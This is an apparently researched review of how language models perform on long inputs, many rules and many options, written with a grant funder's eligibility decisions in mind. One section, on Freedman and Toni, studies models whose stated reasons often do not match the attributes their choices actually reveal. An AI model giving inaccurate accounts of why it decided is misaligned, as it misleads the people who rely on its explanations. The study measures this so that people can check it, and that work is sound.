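Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, mostly on inputs made of ordinary prose, which is closer to what real files contain than blank padding is. Chroma has a commercial interest in finding that models are unreliable on long inputs, because it sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. It did publish its code.

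In the main experiments, the researchers planted one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They varied the length of the collection and put the sentence at 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the collection got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence and the question were less similar in meaning. The better models handled even the dissimilar pairs well on short inputs, so the difficulty of those pairs alone doesn't explain the drop. A funder's rule might refer to "the sum requested" where an applicant has written "the cost to the council would be". A model may connect the two phrases in a ten-page application but miss the connection in a long file.

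Position made no notable difference in this task, so the lost-in-the-middle effect did not appear.

Chroma then added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Unlike Liu's conflicting codes, these questions had one correct answer, so a careful reader could have got them all right. Grant applications contain many similar distractors, such as the doctorate dates of two applicants when the rule concerns only one of them. When the models failed, Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A funder could send the cases with no answer to a human, but would have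 no warning of the confident wrong answers.

All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma offers no firm explanation. Tests padded with disconnected sentences may therefore understate the losses on real documents. The result also weakens the case that length is harmless, since Liu's neutral text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

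Chroma may not have isolated the effect of length, as it claims. Its researchers checked that the surrounding text contained no other answer to the question, but when that text was on the same topic as the planted sentence, a longer text also contained more passages that resembled the answer and could have competed with it.

Two further experiments are closer to ordinary use, but separate the causes less well. In one, models answered 306 questions about long chat histories, using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the relevant parts. Reasoning first improved answers from both versions, but a gap remained. In one error, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for two events when it did. In the other experiment, models had to copy a sequence of up to 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple",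 with one different word among them. Performance got worse as the sequence grew, and models placed the different word correctly most often when it came early. A longer sequence also gave the models more to copy, so this task isn't a test of padding.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have since replaced all the ones that Du and colleagues and Chroma used to test masking, distractors and shuffled text. Liu's results also come from older models. More recent experiments with padding find smaller average losses, but they also find two problems that may not show up in an average.

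Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times with padding and 20 times without, which let them measure changes on single questions. Average accuracy barely moved for the best models: GPT-5.5 changed by less than one point on every benchmark. But a model that goes from right to wrong on five questions and from wrong to right on five others also has the same average as before. So they calculated two more figures, after subtracting what chance alone would produce. The first is the average size of the change per question, whichever way it went. The second is the average loss on the tenth of questions that padding hurt most. These are the results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

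| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question | Loss on worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Length explains only part of this instability. Ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers, and GPT-5.5's loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions stopped growing after 100 tokens, though GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Answers tended to change more on questions where the model was already inconsistent without padding, much as decisions with a small margin are the easiest to change. Models changed their answers on different questions, and the average correlation between models was zero. If that also holds for decisions about records, comparing two models' answers would catch many of these errors.

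These models answered without reasoning. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low made it almost as stable as GPT-5.5, and telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its loss on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce that loss further in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

The second hidden problem is that padding can shorten the reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems and gave them to five reasoning models. All five wrote less before answering and lost accuracy, from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points, while Gemini's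 accuracy did not fall.

To find which part of the reasoning had been lost, the researchers looked at where another model, Qwen3-32B, first reached a candidate answer to easier problems. It took almost as long to reach one with padding as without, and most of the lost reasoning was from afterwards, when the model would normally check its work. They then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With 16,000 tokens of padding in the input, it finished within 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without padding. This complicates using reasoning to handle long inputs, because the same effort setting can produce less checking when the file is longer. Asking for maximum effort in the prompt lengthened the reasoning a little but did not make up for the loss.

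*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with no padding added. The four models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within a task, scores were 1.7 points lower for a fairly long document (the 75th percentile of length) than for a fairly short one (the 25th). The difference was 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 when it was scattered. This can't prove that length caused the difference, because longer documents may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. But it suggests that a file with its attributes spread over many pages is more at risk than one with a summary sheet.

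*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that padding questions to shorter lengths, between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, did not hurt every model, though some did much worse when the padding was English text. As in the control by Lin and colleagues, length was not a general obstacle.

### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can copy the evidence but not use it in a long input, it could copy the evidence out and then answer from the copy. Du and colleagues tested this as a remedy in two steps:

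1. The model receives the whole input and copies out the parts relevant to the question.
2. In a fresh conversation, it receives only those parts and the question, and answers.

With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained much less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark in which the model has to find the relevant documents among many others. Its largest gain was 4 percentage points, from 68.4% to 72.4%, on the harder task at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it gained 2.2 points on that task and nothing on the easier one.

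Shortening the input can't account for all of these gains. Mistral gained 5.6 points even when there was no padding to remove, and GPT-4o gained about 2 points on each task at only 4,000 tokens. The extra step may also help by drawing attention to the evidence or by discarding distracting documents. In the earlier copying runs, Du and colleagues prompted the models to recite the evidence and then answer with the long input still in view, but reported only how well the models copied. The accuracy of those answers would have helped show how much the shortening contributes.

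*ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in a similar set-up. Its method uses the model's attention to select sentences, then repeats them just before the question while leaving the full text in place. Across three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and eight tasks with 128,000-token inputs, average accuracy rose from 24% to 30%. So repeating the evidence can help without shortening the input, at least in small models.

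Keeping the full text also avoids the main danger of the two-step remedy, which is that the model may leave one of the funder's eight eligibility facts out of its extract and then can't recover it in the second conversation. A fixed form with a space for each attribute would make the gap visible, but only if the funder knows in advance which attributes matter.

The timing and amount of copying may matter as well. According to *RecaLLM* (2026), models looked up a value less accurately after working through a mathematics problem than before it, largely because they copied it wrongly. That is a reason to have models recite before any other reasoning. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Opus 4.5, were less accurate when their reasoning repeated more of the input. Hard problems might cause both the copying and the errors, but the correlation gives some reason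 to ask models to recite only the relevant attributes.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, extended this idea with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by storing each long input as files and letting the model open parts of them with command-line tools. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and continued in a new one. On seven benchmarks with long inputs, scores ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher than when the model was given everything at once. The results are encouraging for processing long files, but they are weak evidence about the effect of length, because the tools also let the model search and process the text. Some inputs also exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, which may account for some of the largest gains.

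## Experiments that add attributes, rules or options

Unlike padding, adding thirty applicants to a funder's shortlist or ten conditions to its rules gives the model more to compare or check. Most experiments that enlarge the decision in this way add options or rules, and evidence about adding attributes to a single record is mostly indirect.

### From 5 options to 640

Lin and colleagues gave models a question with a numbered list of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options, exactly one of which was correct. They tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on 200 questions from each dataset. In HotpotQA, each option is a passage of about 90 tokens, and the model must pick the one relevant to the question. In MIMIC, which comes from hospital records, the model must pick a diagnosis. Other datasets involve classifying research papers or products.

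Accuracy fell on every dataset as the list of options grew. It fell even on the research papers, where all 160 options together take up only about 1,400 tokens, roughly a third the length of a ten-page application.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. These results come from a larger run with 1,000 HotpotQA questions:

| Model | 5 options | 160 options | Simple prediction for 160 |
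|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 62.2% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% | 76% |

On MIMIC, the researchers tested up to 640 options and added OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. Random guessing among 640 options would score 0.2%. With 640 options, Qwen3-30B scored about 9%, Llama-3.1-8B about 2% and Phi-4-mini about 0%.

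The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the accuracy expected if every wrong option had the same small chance of beating the right one, independently of the others. A question with 5 options has 4 wrong ones, and one with 160 has 159, so the predicted accuracy with 160 options is the 5-option accuracy raised to the power 159/4. All three models did better than predicted, and so did GPT-5.4 on MIMIC, where the same calculation gives 55% with 160 options and 9% with 640. The predictions are too low because most wrong options have almost no chance of beating the right one, and the errors cluster on questions where one or two wrong options are strong competitors.

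A model that compared options equally well at any list length would still lose accuracy as the list grew, because a longer list contains more wrong options it could choose. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models compare options less well in long lists. To find out whether they do, we have to look at how the models choose.

### A shrinking lead

Lin and colleagues scored each option by the log-probability that the model would answer with that option's number. They subtracted the strongest wrong option's score from the right option's score and called the difference the "gold margin", though it measures the model's preference and not how clear-cut the case is. As the number of options on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the average gold margin per answer token fell from 1.97 to 0.80 in Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 in Phi-4-mini. A negative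 value means the strongest wrong option outscored the right one on average.

Most of the shrinkage came from a lower score for the right answer, while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly stable. The researchers conclude that the model loses confidence in the right answer, and that the wrong options do not become much stronger. But these two explanations are hard to separate, because the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. In one model, the right answer's average probability fell from 0.88 to 0.44, while that of the strongest wrong option rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The combined probability of the other 158 options rose from 0.01 to 0.34, an increase that could consist of small gains across many of them.

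### The pull of early options

The effect of position is better evidence that long lists cause a fault in how models choose. On MIMIC with 160 options, 81% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices and 46% of Qwen3-30B's came from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. This bias toward early options got stronger as lists grew. It remained when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers.

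To see how this produces errors, Lin and colleagues ran a further experiment in three steps:

1. They left the right answer out and recorded which wrong option the model preferred.
2. They inserted the right answer at different places in the same list.
3. They checked whether the model switched to it.

With 80 options, the later the right answer came, the more often Llama-3.1-8B kept its original wrong choice. Stronger models sometimes did slightly better when the right answer was near the end. The other options and the input length stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference. If a funder gives a model its applications in alphabetical order, an applicant called Young may have a worse chance than one called Adams.

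The models' attention did not match their choices. With 80 HotpotQA options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more to later options, yet both tended to choose early ones. One possible explanation is that information from early tokens can reach the answer by more routes, as Barbero and colleagues proved, but Lin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

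### Added tokens against added options

In their padding control, Lin and colleagues kept the options fixed and added 235 to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy without padding and the average change, in percentage points, across six padding lengths.

| Model | HotpotQA, no padding | Change | MIMIC, no padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.0% | +6.4 | 35.0% | −3.6 |
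| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.0% | −0.4 | 80.0% | −2.5 |

The largest loss at any length was 8.5 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on MIMIC. By comparison, going from 5 to 160 options lowered the same model's score by 33 points on HotpotQA and Phi-4-mini's score by 76 points on MIMIC. In a second control, the researchers made the wrong options wordier. With 160 options, this raised the average MIMIC prompt from 13,120 to 20,075 tokens but did not consistently reproduce the losses from adding options.

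Padding still lowered every model's accuracy on MIMIC at every length tested. Phi-4-mini lost 5.5 points with 235 added tokens and 5.0 with 7,520, so some of the loss came from the presence of padding rather than its amount.

These losses are much smaller than the ones Du and colleagues found with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They saw much of the harm within about 7,000 tokens, and even when they masked 7,500 tokens of padding, the model lost 15.9 points on MMLU and 35.0 on the variable sum. The shorter padding therefore doesn't explain the gap, but three other differences might.

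One possible explanation for the gap is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues usually put the padding between the two. Lin and colleagues do not say where they put theirs, and if it came before or after the whole problem, the model could still read the question and the options together. But distance can explain only part of the gap, because Llama-3.1-8B also lost up to 20 points, depending on the task, when 30,000 tokens of whitespace came before both the evidence and the question.

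The type of task is a more convincing explanation. Picking a HotpotQA passage mostly requires matching it to the question, which resembles the simple lookups that stayed accurate under neutral padding in Liu's experiments. The variable sum requires three lookups and an addition, and MMLU requires knowledge and often reasoning. The control fits this pattern, because padding barely hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance on HotpotQA but did hurt it on MIMIC, where the model has to infer a diagnosis.

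The content of the padding probably also matters. Lin and colleagues repeated a 47-token passage that states it is irrelevant to the question and answer choices. This may be easier to ignore than essays, and Phi-4-mini's gain on HotpotQA suggests that the passage worked partly as an instruction. Running the variable sum with this passage and HotpotQA with essays would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the padding.

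The control also did not increase the number of options and the amount of padding together, so it can't show whether padding does more harm when a model has 160 options to compare.

### Many rules at once

A model has to apply every rule a funder adds, whereas it still picks only one option when more are added. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, with each word counted as one instruction. Even the best models followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500.

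Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarises three patterns of decline. Some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. The models' errors were mostly omitted words, and with 150 to 200 instructions they omitted more from the end of the list than from the beginning.

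These figures are out of date. In a 2026 rerun, the newest models could handle about ten times as many instructions as those of a year before, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Including a word in a report requires little judgement, so the rerun does not show that models improved as much at making decisions.

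A model can also follow most of its instructions on average but often fail to follow all of them together. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models up to ten instructions about the form of a text, such as how many paragraphs to write or which words to avoid. According to Kutomanov's summary, GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions when it had one and 85% when it had ten, but the share of texts that followed every instruction fell from 94% to 21%.

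Two effects produce that fall. If per-rule accuracy had stayed at 94% and errors were independent, the model would follow all ten rules 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% of the time. At the lower accuracy of 85%, it would do so 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, close to the 21% observed. The need to get all ten rules right, even at 94% accuracy on each, therefore accounts for a drop of about 40 points, and the fall in per-rule accuracy accounts for most of the rest. The formula pᵐ works well here if p is measured with all ten rules in force. A funder that measured p by testing one rule at a time would expect more than twice as many fully correct results as it would get.

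Harada and colleagues also used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability, to predict the share of fully correct texts from the number of instructions alone. The error was about 10%, even for combinations of instructions that had not been used to fit the model. When they checked texts written under ten instructions with a program, 21% passed, but 66% of the same texts passed when a language model judged them. Studies that rely on such judges can therefore badly understate the harm from adding rules.

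The number of rules is an imperfect measure of load because following one rule can make another harder to follow. In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five other style rules. Kutomanov points out that such data can't show how much of the fall is due to the model's limits and how much to a harder task, since each rule restricts how the model can satisfy the others. A funder's cutoffs don't interfere in this way, since whether the sum requested is below £500,000 doesn't affect whether the project is shorter than five years.

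Kutomanov's own experiment uses rules that don't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another, and every replacement has one right answer. From 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, Kutomanov estimated that it could handle 37 to 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the estimate fell to 18 or 19. So the number of rules the model could handle depended on how often it had to apply them.

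The 95% accuracy is for single replacements. If a record needed 37 replacements and the errors were independent, 15% of records would be entirely correct. The rules also only require looking up a word and copying its substitute, whereas most of a funder's rules require reading a value and comparing it with a cutoff.

More rules usually mean a longer prompt, so most of these experiments don't separate load from length. An experiment by Wang and Sun, described in Kutomanov's review, does separate them. A model reads a stream of updates to labelled values and has to report the latest value for each label. With the input length held fixed, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. This is strong evidence that load can severely reduce accuracy without any increase in length. The task is unusually hard in one respect, because the text contains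 many outdated values that can be mistaken for the latest ones. A grant application contains fewer outdated values, though a budget revised several times would come close.

It is less clear whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at some number of rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests how many constraints models can satisfy at once and describes abrupt "phase transitions". Joint accuracy, the share of answers that follow every rule, can drop sharply even if per-rule accuracy declines smoothly. If errors are independent, joint accuracy is pᵐ for m rules and per-rule accuracy p, which falls quickly once m is large. With 80 rules, even 97% accuracy per rule would leave only 9% of answers fully correct. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which used 10 to 160 rules, almost no answer from any of five models followed all the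 rules once there were 80.

### Ranking by several conditions

*Multi-Conditional Ranking with Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2024) comes closer to testing whether a model can settle conflicts between rules than tests that only require it to follow a list of them. Its test, MCRank, gives a model three, five or seven items and one to three conditions for ordering them. For example, a user might want films sorted by length (low priority) and by rating (medium priority), but with the highest-rated film last because they have already seen it (high priority).

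The models included GPT-4, OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. All of them did well with three items and one condition, but with seven items and three conditions they almost never got the whole order right. Length can't be the main reason, because the longest items have 150 tokens, so seven of them come to only about 1,000.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the measure, which counts the whole answer as wrong if a single item is misplaced. Three items have 6 possible orders, and seven have 5,040. The average share of items in the right place stayed well above zero even in the hardest setting. The two measures differ in the same way as joint and per-attribute accuracy. For a funder, the average share may be more relevant, because swapping the applications in sixth and seventh place rarely changes which ones get money.

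Pezeshkpour and Hruschka improved the results by splitting the task up. The model first extracts the conditions from the request, sorts them by priority, and applies them to the list one at a time. This raised accuracy by up to 14.4 percentage points but required several requests instead of one. GPT-4 gained the most and was also best at the extraction and sorting, which it got right 97% of the time with three conditions and short items, and 86% with paragraphs.

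MCRank, however, uses a non-compensatory rule. The user states which condition takes priority, and a high-priority condition overrides a low-priority one, however large the difference on the low-priority one. No part of MCRank therefore tests whether a model can weigh conditions against each other, as in a weighted sum.

### Many problems in one prompt

A funder can also save money by sending fifty applications in one prompt and asking for a separate verdict on each. *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) tested this approach on simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with between 3 and 100 texts in a prompt. Seven models, the best of which was GPT-4, averaged 75.5% accuracy with one text at a time and 72.3% with many at once.

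The same models did far worse when asked to list the texts in each category than when asked to label each text in turn. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower when one answer covered all the categories and 32.0 points lower when each prompt covered one category. The gap appeared even with three or five texts. When the researchers replaced each text with its correct label, the stronger models selected the right ones almost perfectly, so the models' trouble was in combining classification with selection. Telling them to classify first and then select raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points on average.

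These models are several generations old, but the result suggests a simple precaution. The funder can ask the model for a verdict on each of fifty applications and then use a spreadsheet to list the ineligible ones, rather than asking the model for that list.

In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2025), the same researchers found that putting several texts in one prompt could cut the cost per classification by 31% to 82% while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy. But when they mixed different kinds of reasoning problem in one prompt, both models they tested did worse than would be expected from their results on single problems, even with only a few problems in the prompt. A record with eight different eligibility checks is more like these mixed prompts than like a batch of fifty film reviews to classify.

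Neither experiment requires the model to weigh attributes against each other, because each problem has its own answer and the model doesn't have to combine them. The experiments show how per-attribute accuracy changes when a model has to answer many questions at once. A decision also requires combining the answers, and the selection results show that models can do two steps well separately and still fail when they have to do both together.

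### Smaller groups and shuffled lists

Lin and colleagues tested small models using step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, worked examples and comparisons of options in pairs. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but it still fell substantially as options were added. Two ways of reorganising the choice worked better.

The first is to hold a knockout tournament:

1. Divide the options into small groups.
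2. Have the model pick one winner from each group.
3. Divide the winners into new groups and repeat until one option is left.

The second is to shuffle the list:

1. Put all the options in several random orders.
2. Have the model choose once from each order.
3. If the choices differ, have it make a final choice among them.

The tournament means that the model never compares many options at once. Shuffling leaves the long list intact but gives every option a chance to appear early. Lin and colleagues report that each method gained roughly 20 points with 160 options on both HotpotQA and MIMIC. Their cost comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

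| Method | Accuracy | Requests per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Tournament | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

The number of requests is a poor guide to cost. The 42 requests are consistent with groups of five, with 32 groups in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. The model would read 201 options, a quarter more than in a single pass, although every request also repeats the question. With five shuffles, it would read 800. If each application were 4,000 tokens long, that difference would affect the bill more than the number of requests. Groups of 10 or 20 were generally more accurate than groups of five, and would need only 19 or 9 requests.

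A tournament can't recover the correct option once an early round eliminates it. Llama-3.1-8B picks correctly from five HotpotQA options about 95% of the time, so four rounds at that rate would give 82% accuracy. The actual figure was 71%, probably because options that have won earlier rounds are harder to rule out than randomly chosen ones. A funder with money for several projects would also have to let more than one application through from each group, since two of the best may land in the same group.

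The evidence for shuffling is inconsistent. To check that the gain did not depend on the particular random orders, the researchers repeated the method five times with the same model, dataset and number of options. Accuracy averaged 54.4%, below the 57.5% from a single pass and far below the 76.5% in the cost comparison. They present the small variation between the five runs as a sign of reliability but do not explain the discrepancy. Until it is explained, the tournament has better support, even though its reported gain in the cost comparison is smaller.

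### Scoring before choosing

Both methods still leave each choice to the model's overall impression. Another approach has the model supply the ingredients of a decision and leaves the final calculation to ordinary software. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, designed such a method for decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as which fruit a farmer should plant:

1. The model lists the unknown factors that matter, such as next year's weather and prices, with a few possible values for each.
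2. It rates how likely each value is, on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and software turns the ratings into probabilities.
3. Software draws possible futures from these probabilities and pairs them with the options. The model ranks small batches of the pairs, for example "apples, with drought and high prices" against "pears, with good weather and low prices". A statistical model then turns the rankings into a utility, a number for how good each outcome is.
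4. Software calculates the average utility of each option and picks the highest.

In symbols, the last step computes

U(a) = Σ π(θ) × u(θ, a)

where a is an option, θ a possible future, π(θ) its probability and u(θ, a) the utility of choosing a if θ happens. This has the same form as the funder's weighted sum, with probabilities as the weights.

The researchers tested DeLLMa on 120 choices between fruits and 120 between stocks, with two to seven options each. At its best, it picked the most profitable fruit 73.3% of the time and the most profitable stock 64.2% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, when asked directly, scored 33.3% and 35.0%. For a choice between four fruits, asking GPT-4 directly took one request and 495 tokens, while the most thorough version of DeLLMa took 10 requests and 20,639 tokens.

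These results are weak evidence of how the method would do on new decisions, because all 120 fruit problems are combinations of the same seven fruits, and a single year's revenues determine the right answers. The best fruit appears in 63 of the 120 problems. A method that always picked it when it was available, and was wrong every other time, would score 52.5%, compared with 30% for random guessing. The stock problems have the same structure and depend on one month's prices. A gain of 40 points could therefore come from ranking just one or two fruits differently.

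The gain also did not appear with GPT-4o, a newer model. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of DeLLMa with GPT-4o on the same problems. The two versions averaged 30.8% and 35.4%, compared with 38.8% when GPT-4o was asked directly.

DecisionFlow, Chen and colleagues' own method, is closer to what a grant funder does. The model lists the attributes of each option, weights them, drops the ones that matter least and adds up the weighted scores. With GPT-4o it averaged 70.7% on the two sets of problems. This result has the same weakness as DeLLMa's, since it relies on the same seven fruits and seven stocks. Accuracy also depended on how many attributes the method kept. On the fruit problems, it was 76.7% with the three most important attributes for each fruit, 52.5% with two and 59.2% with no selection. They compared these settings on the same problems as the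 main results, so the best figure is probably optimistic.

When three people checked 80 of DecisionFlow's decisions step by step, they found the most errors in the weighting and filtering. The model sometimes assigned a poor value to an attribute or discarded one that mattered. A funder that has written down its weights can skip the model's weighting and filtering by having the model read or score each attribute and using a spreadsheet for the multiplication and addition. If the weights aren't written down, the model has to choose them, and the funder needs a way to find out which attributes the model actually used.

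## Choice experiments that recover which attributes a model uses

A funder that lets the model decide how much each attribute counts can ask it which attributes mattered, or infer this from its choices. Economists infer it for people by showing someone many pairs of options, recording which option the person picks from each pair, and calculating how much each attribute must count to produce those choices. Researchers now run the same experiments on language models.

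### From choices to weights

Suppose each application has only two attributes, importance and feasibility, and each can be low, medium or high. The funder makes up many pairs of applications in which the two attributes vary independently. Real applications are less useful because strong teams tend to do well on both, so a model that used only importance would seem to reward feasibility too.

For each pair, let d₁ be the number of levels by which application A beats application B on importance, and d₂ the same for feasibility. A logit model assumes that

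ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂

where P is the probability that the model picks A. The left side is called the log-odds and is 0 when both picks are equally likely. The weights are β₁ and β₂, and β₀ captures any preference for an application just because it is labelled A or comes first. Software finds the values that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose the model has no such preference, and it picks A 88% of the time when A is one level better on importance alone and 73% when A is one level better on feasibility alone. Since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 and ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, the weights are about 2 for importance and 1 for feasibility. If A is one level better on importance but one level worse on feasibility, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so the model should pick A 73% of the time. If A is one level better on importance but two levels worse on feasibility, it should pick A half the time.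 Checking such predictions on new pairs shows whether the weights describe the model's behaviour.

Only the ratio of the weights is comparable between models, because the size of the weights also depends on how consistently a model chooses. For example, a model with weights of 4 and 2 has the same priorities as one with weights of 2 and 1, but its choices are more consistent.

### The reasons a model gives

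Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this method to check models' explanations. Four models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high (for drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and each option was better than the other on at least one. In the same reply as its choice, the model named the attribute it said mattered most. The researchers fitted weights to the choices on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others. On each test problem, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options' ratings, and they took the attribute that most favoured the predicted choice as the revealed one.

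The weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that counted all four attributes equally. The attribute that the model named matched the revealed one 61.0% of the time. These are the averages over the three subjects:

| Model | Choices predicted, without reasoning | Choices predicted, with reasoning | Reasons matched, without reasoning | Reasons matched, with reasoning |
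|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

Reasoning improved the match in three of the four models. For the two GPT models, "without" means minimal reasoning effort and "with" means low. Ministral's reasoning version was trained separately, and its choices were harder to predict, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

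The 61.0% agreement is hard to interpret on its own. In about a fifth of cases, the weights predicted the wrong option. The revealed attribute then favoured an option the model had rejected, so even an accurate reason would rarely match it. But chance agreement is also much higher than 25%, even with four attributes, because the chosen option was often better on only one or two of them. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, a model that named at random one of the attributes favouring its choice would match about half the time.

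Changing the options gives better evidence. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the one the weights identified as the main support for the model's choice. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Two answers to the same problem, across repeated runs and layouts, agreed only 73% of the time. Some choices would therefore have changed anyway, but that doesn't explain the gap between 59.2% and 36.0%.

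Explanations were most reliable when one attribute clearly dominated. In the quarter of cases with the clearest leader, the model named the wrong attribute 11.0% of the time, compared with 42.0% in the quarter where the top two counted almost equally. Asking the model in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was did not help overall. The top-scored attribute matched the revealed attribute 61.3% of the time.

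A model's explanation is therefore a reasonable first guess about how it decided, but it may be wrong. If the funder tells a rejected applicant that feasibility was decisive because the model named it, the applicant may fix the plan and be rejected again. It would be safer for the funder to first raise only the feasibility score and rerun the decision to see if it changes. Explanations may be less reliable when there are more attributes, though there is little evidence for this. In a check with six attributes of hospital security plans, the weights predicted 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's choices, but the reasons it gave matched the weights only 56.0% of the time.

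### What a hotel room is worth

When one of the attributes is a price, dividing another attribute's weight by the weight of one dollar of price, and reversing the sign, gives the most the model would pay for that attribute. For example, if a harbour view adds 0.5 to the log-odds and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.1, the model would pay up to HK$500 for the view.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms 240 times for a traveller they knew nothing about. The rooms varied in seven attributes, including price. The last column gives estimates for people, taken from an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. All values are in Hong Kong dollars.

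| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Hotel club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free minibar with alcohol | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

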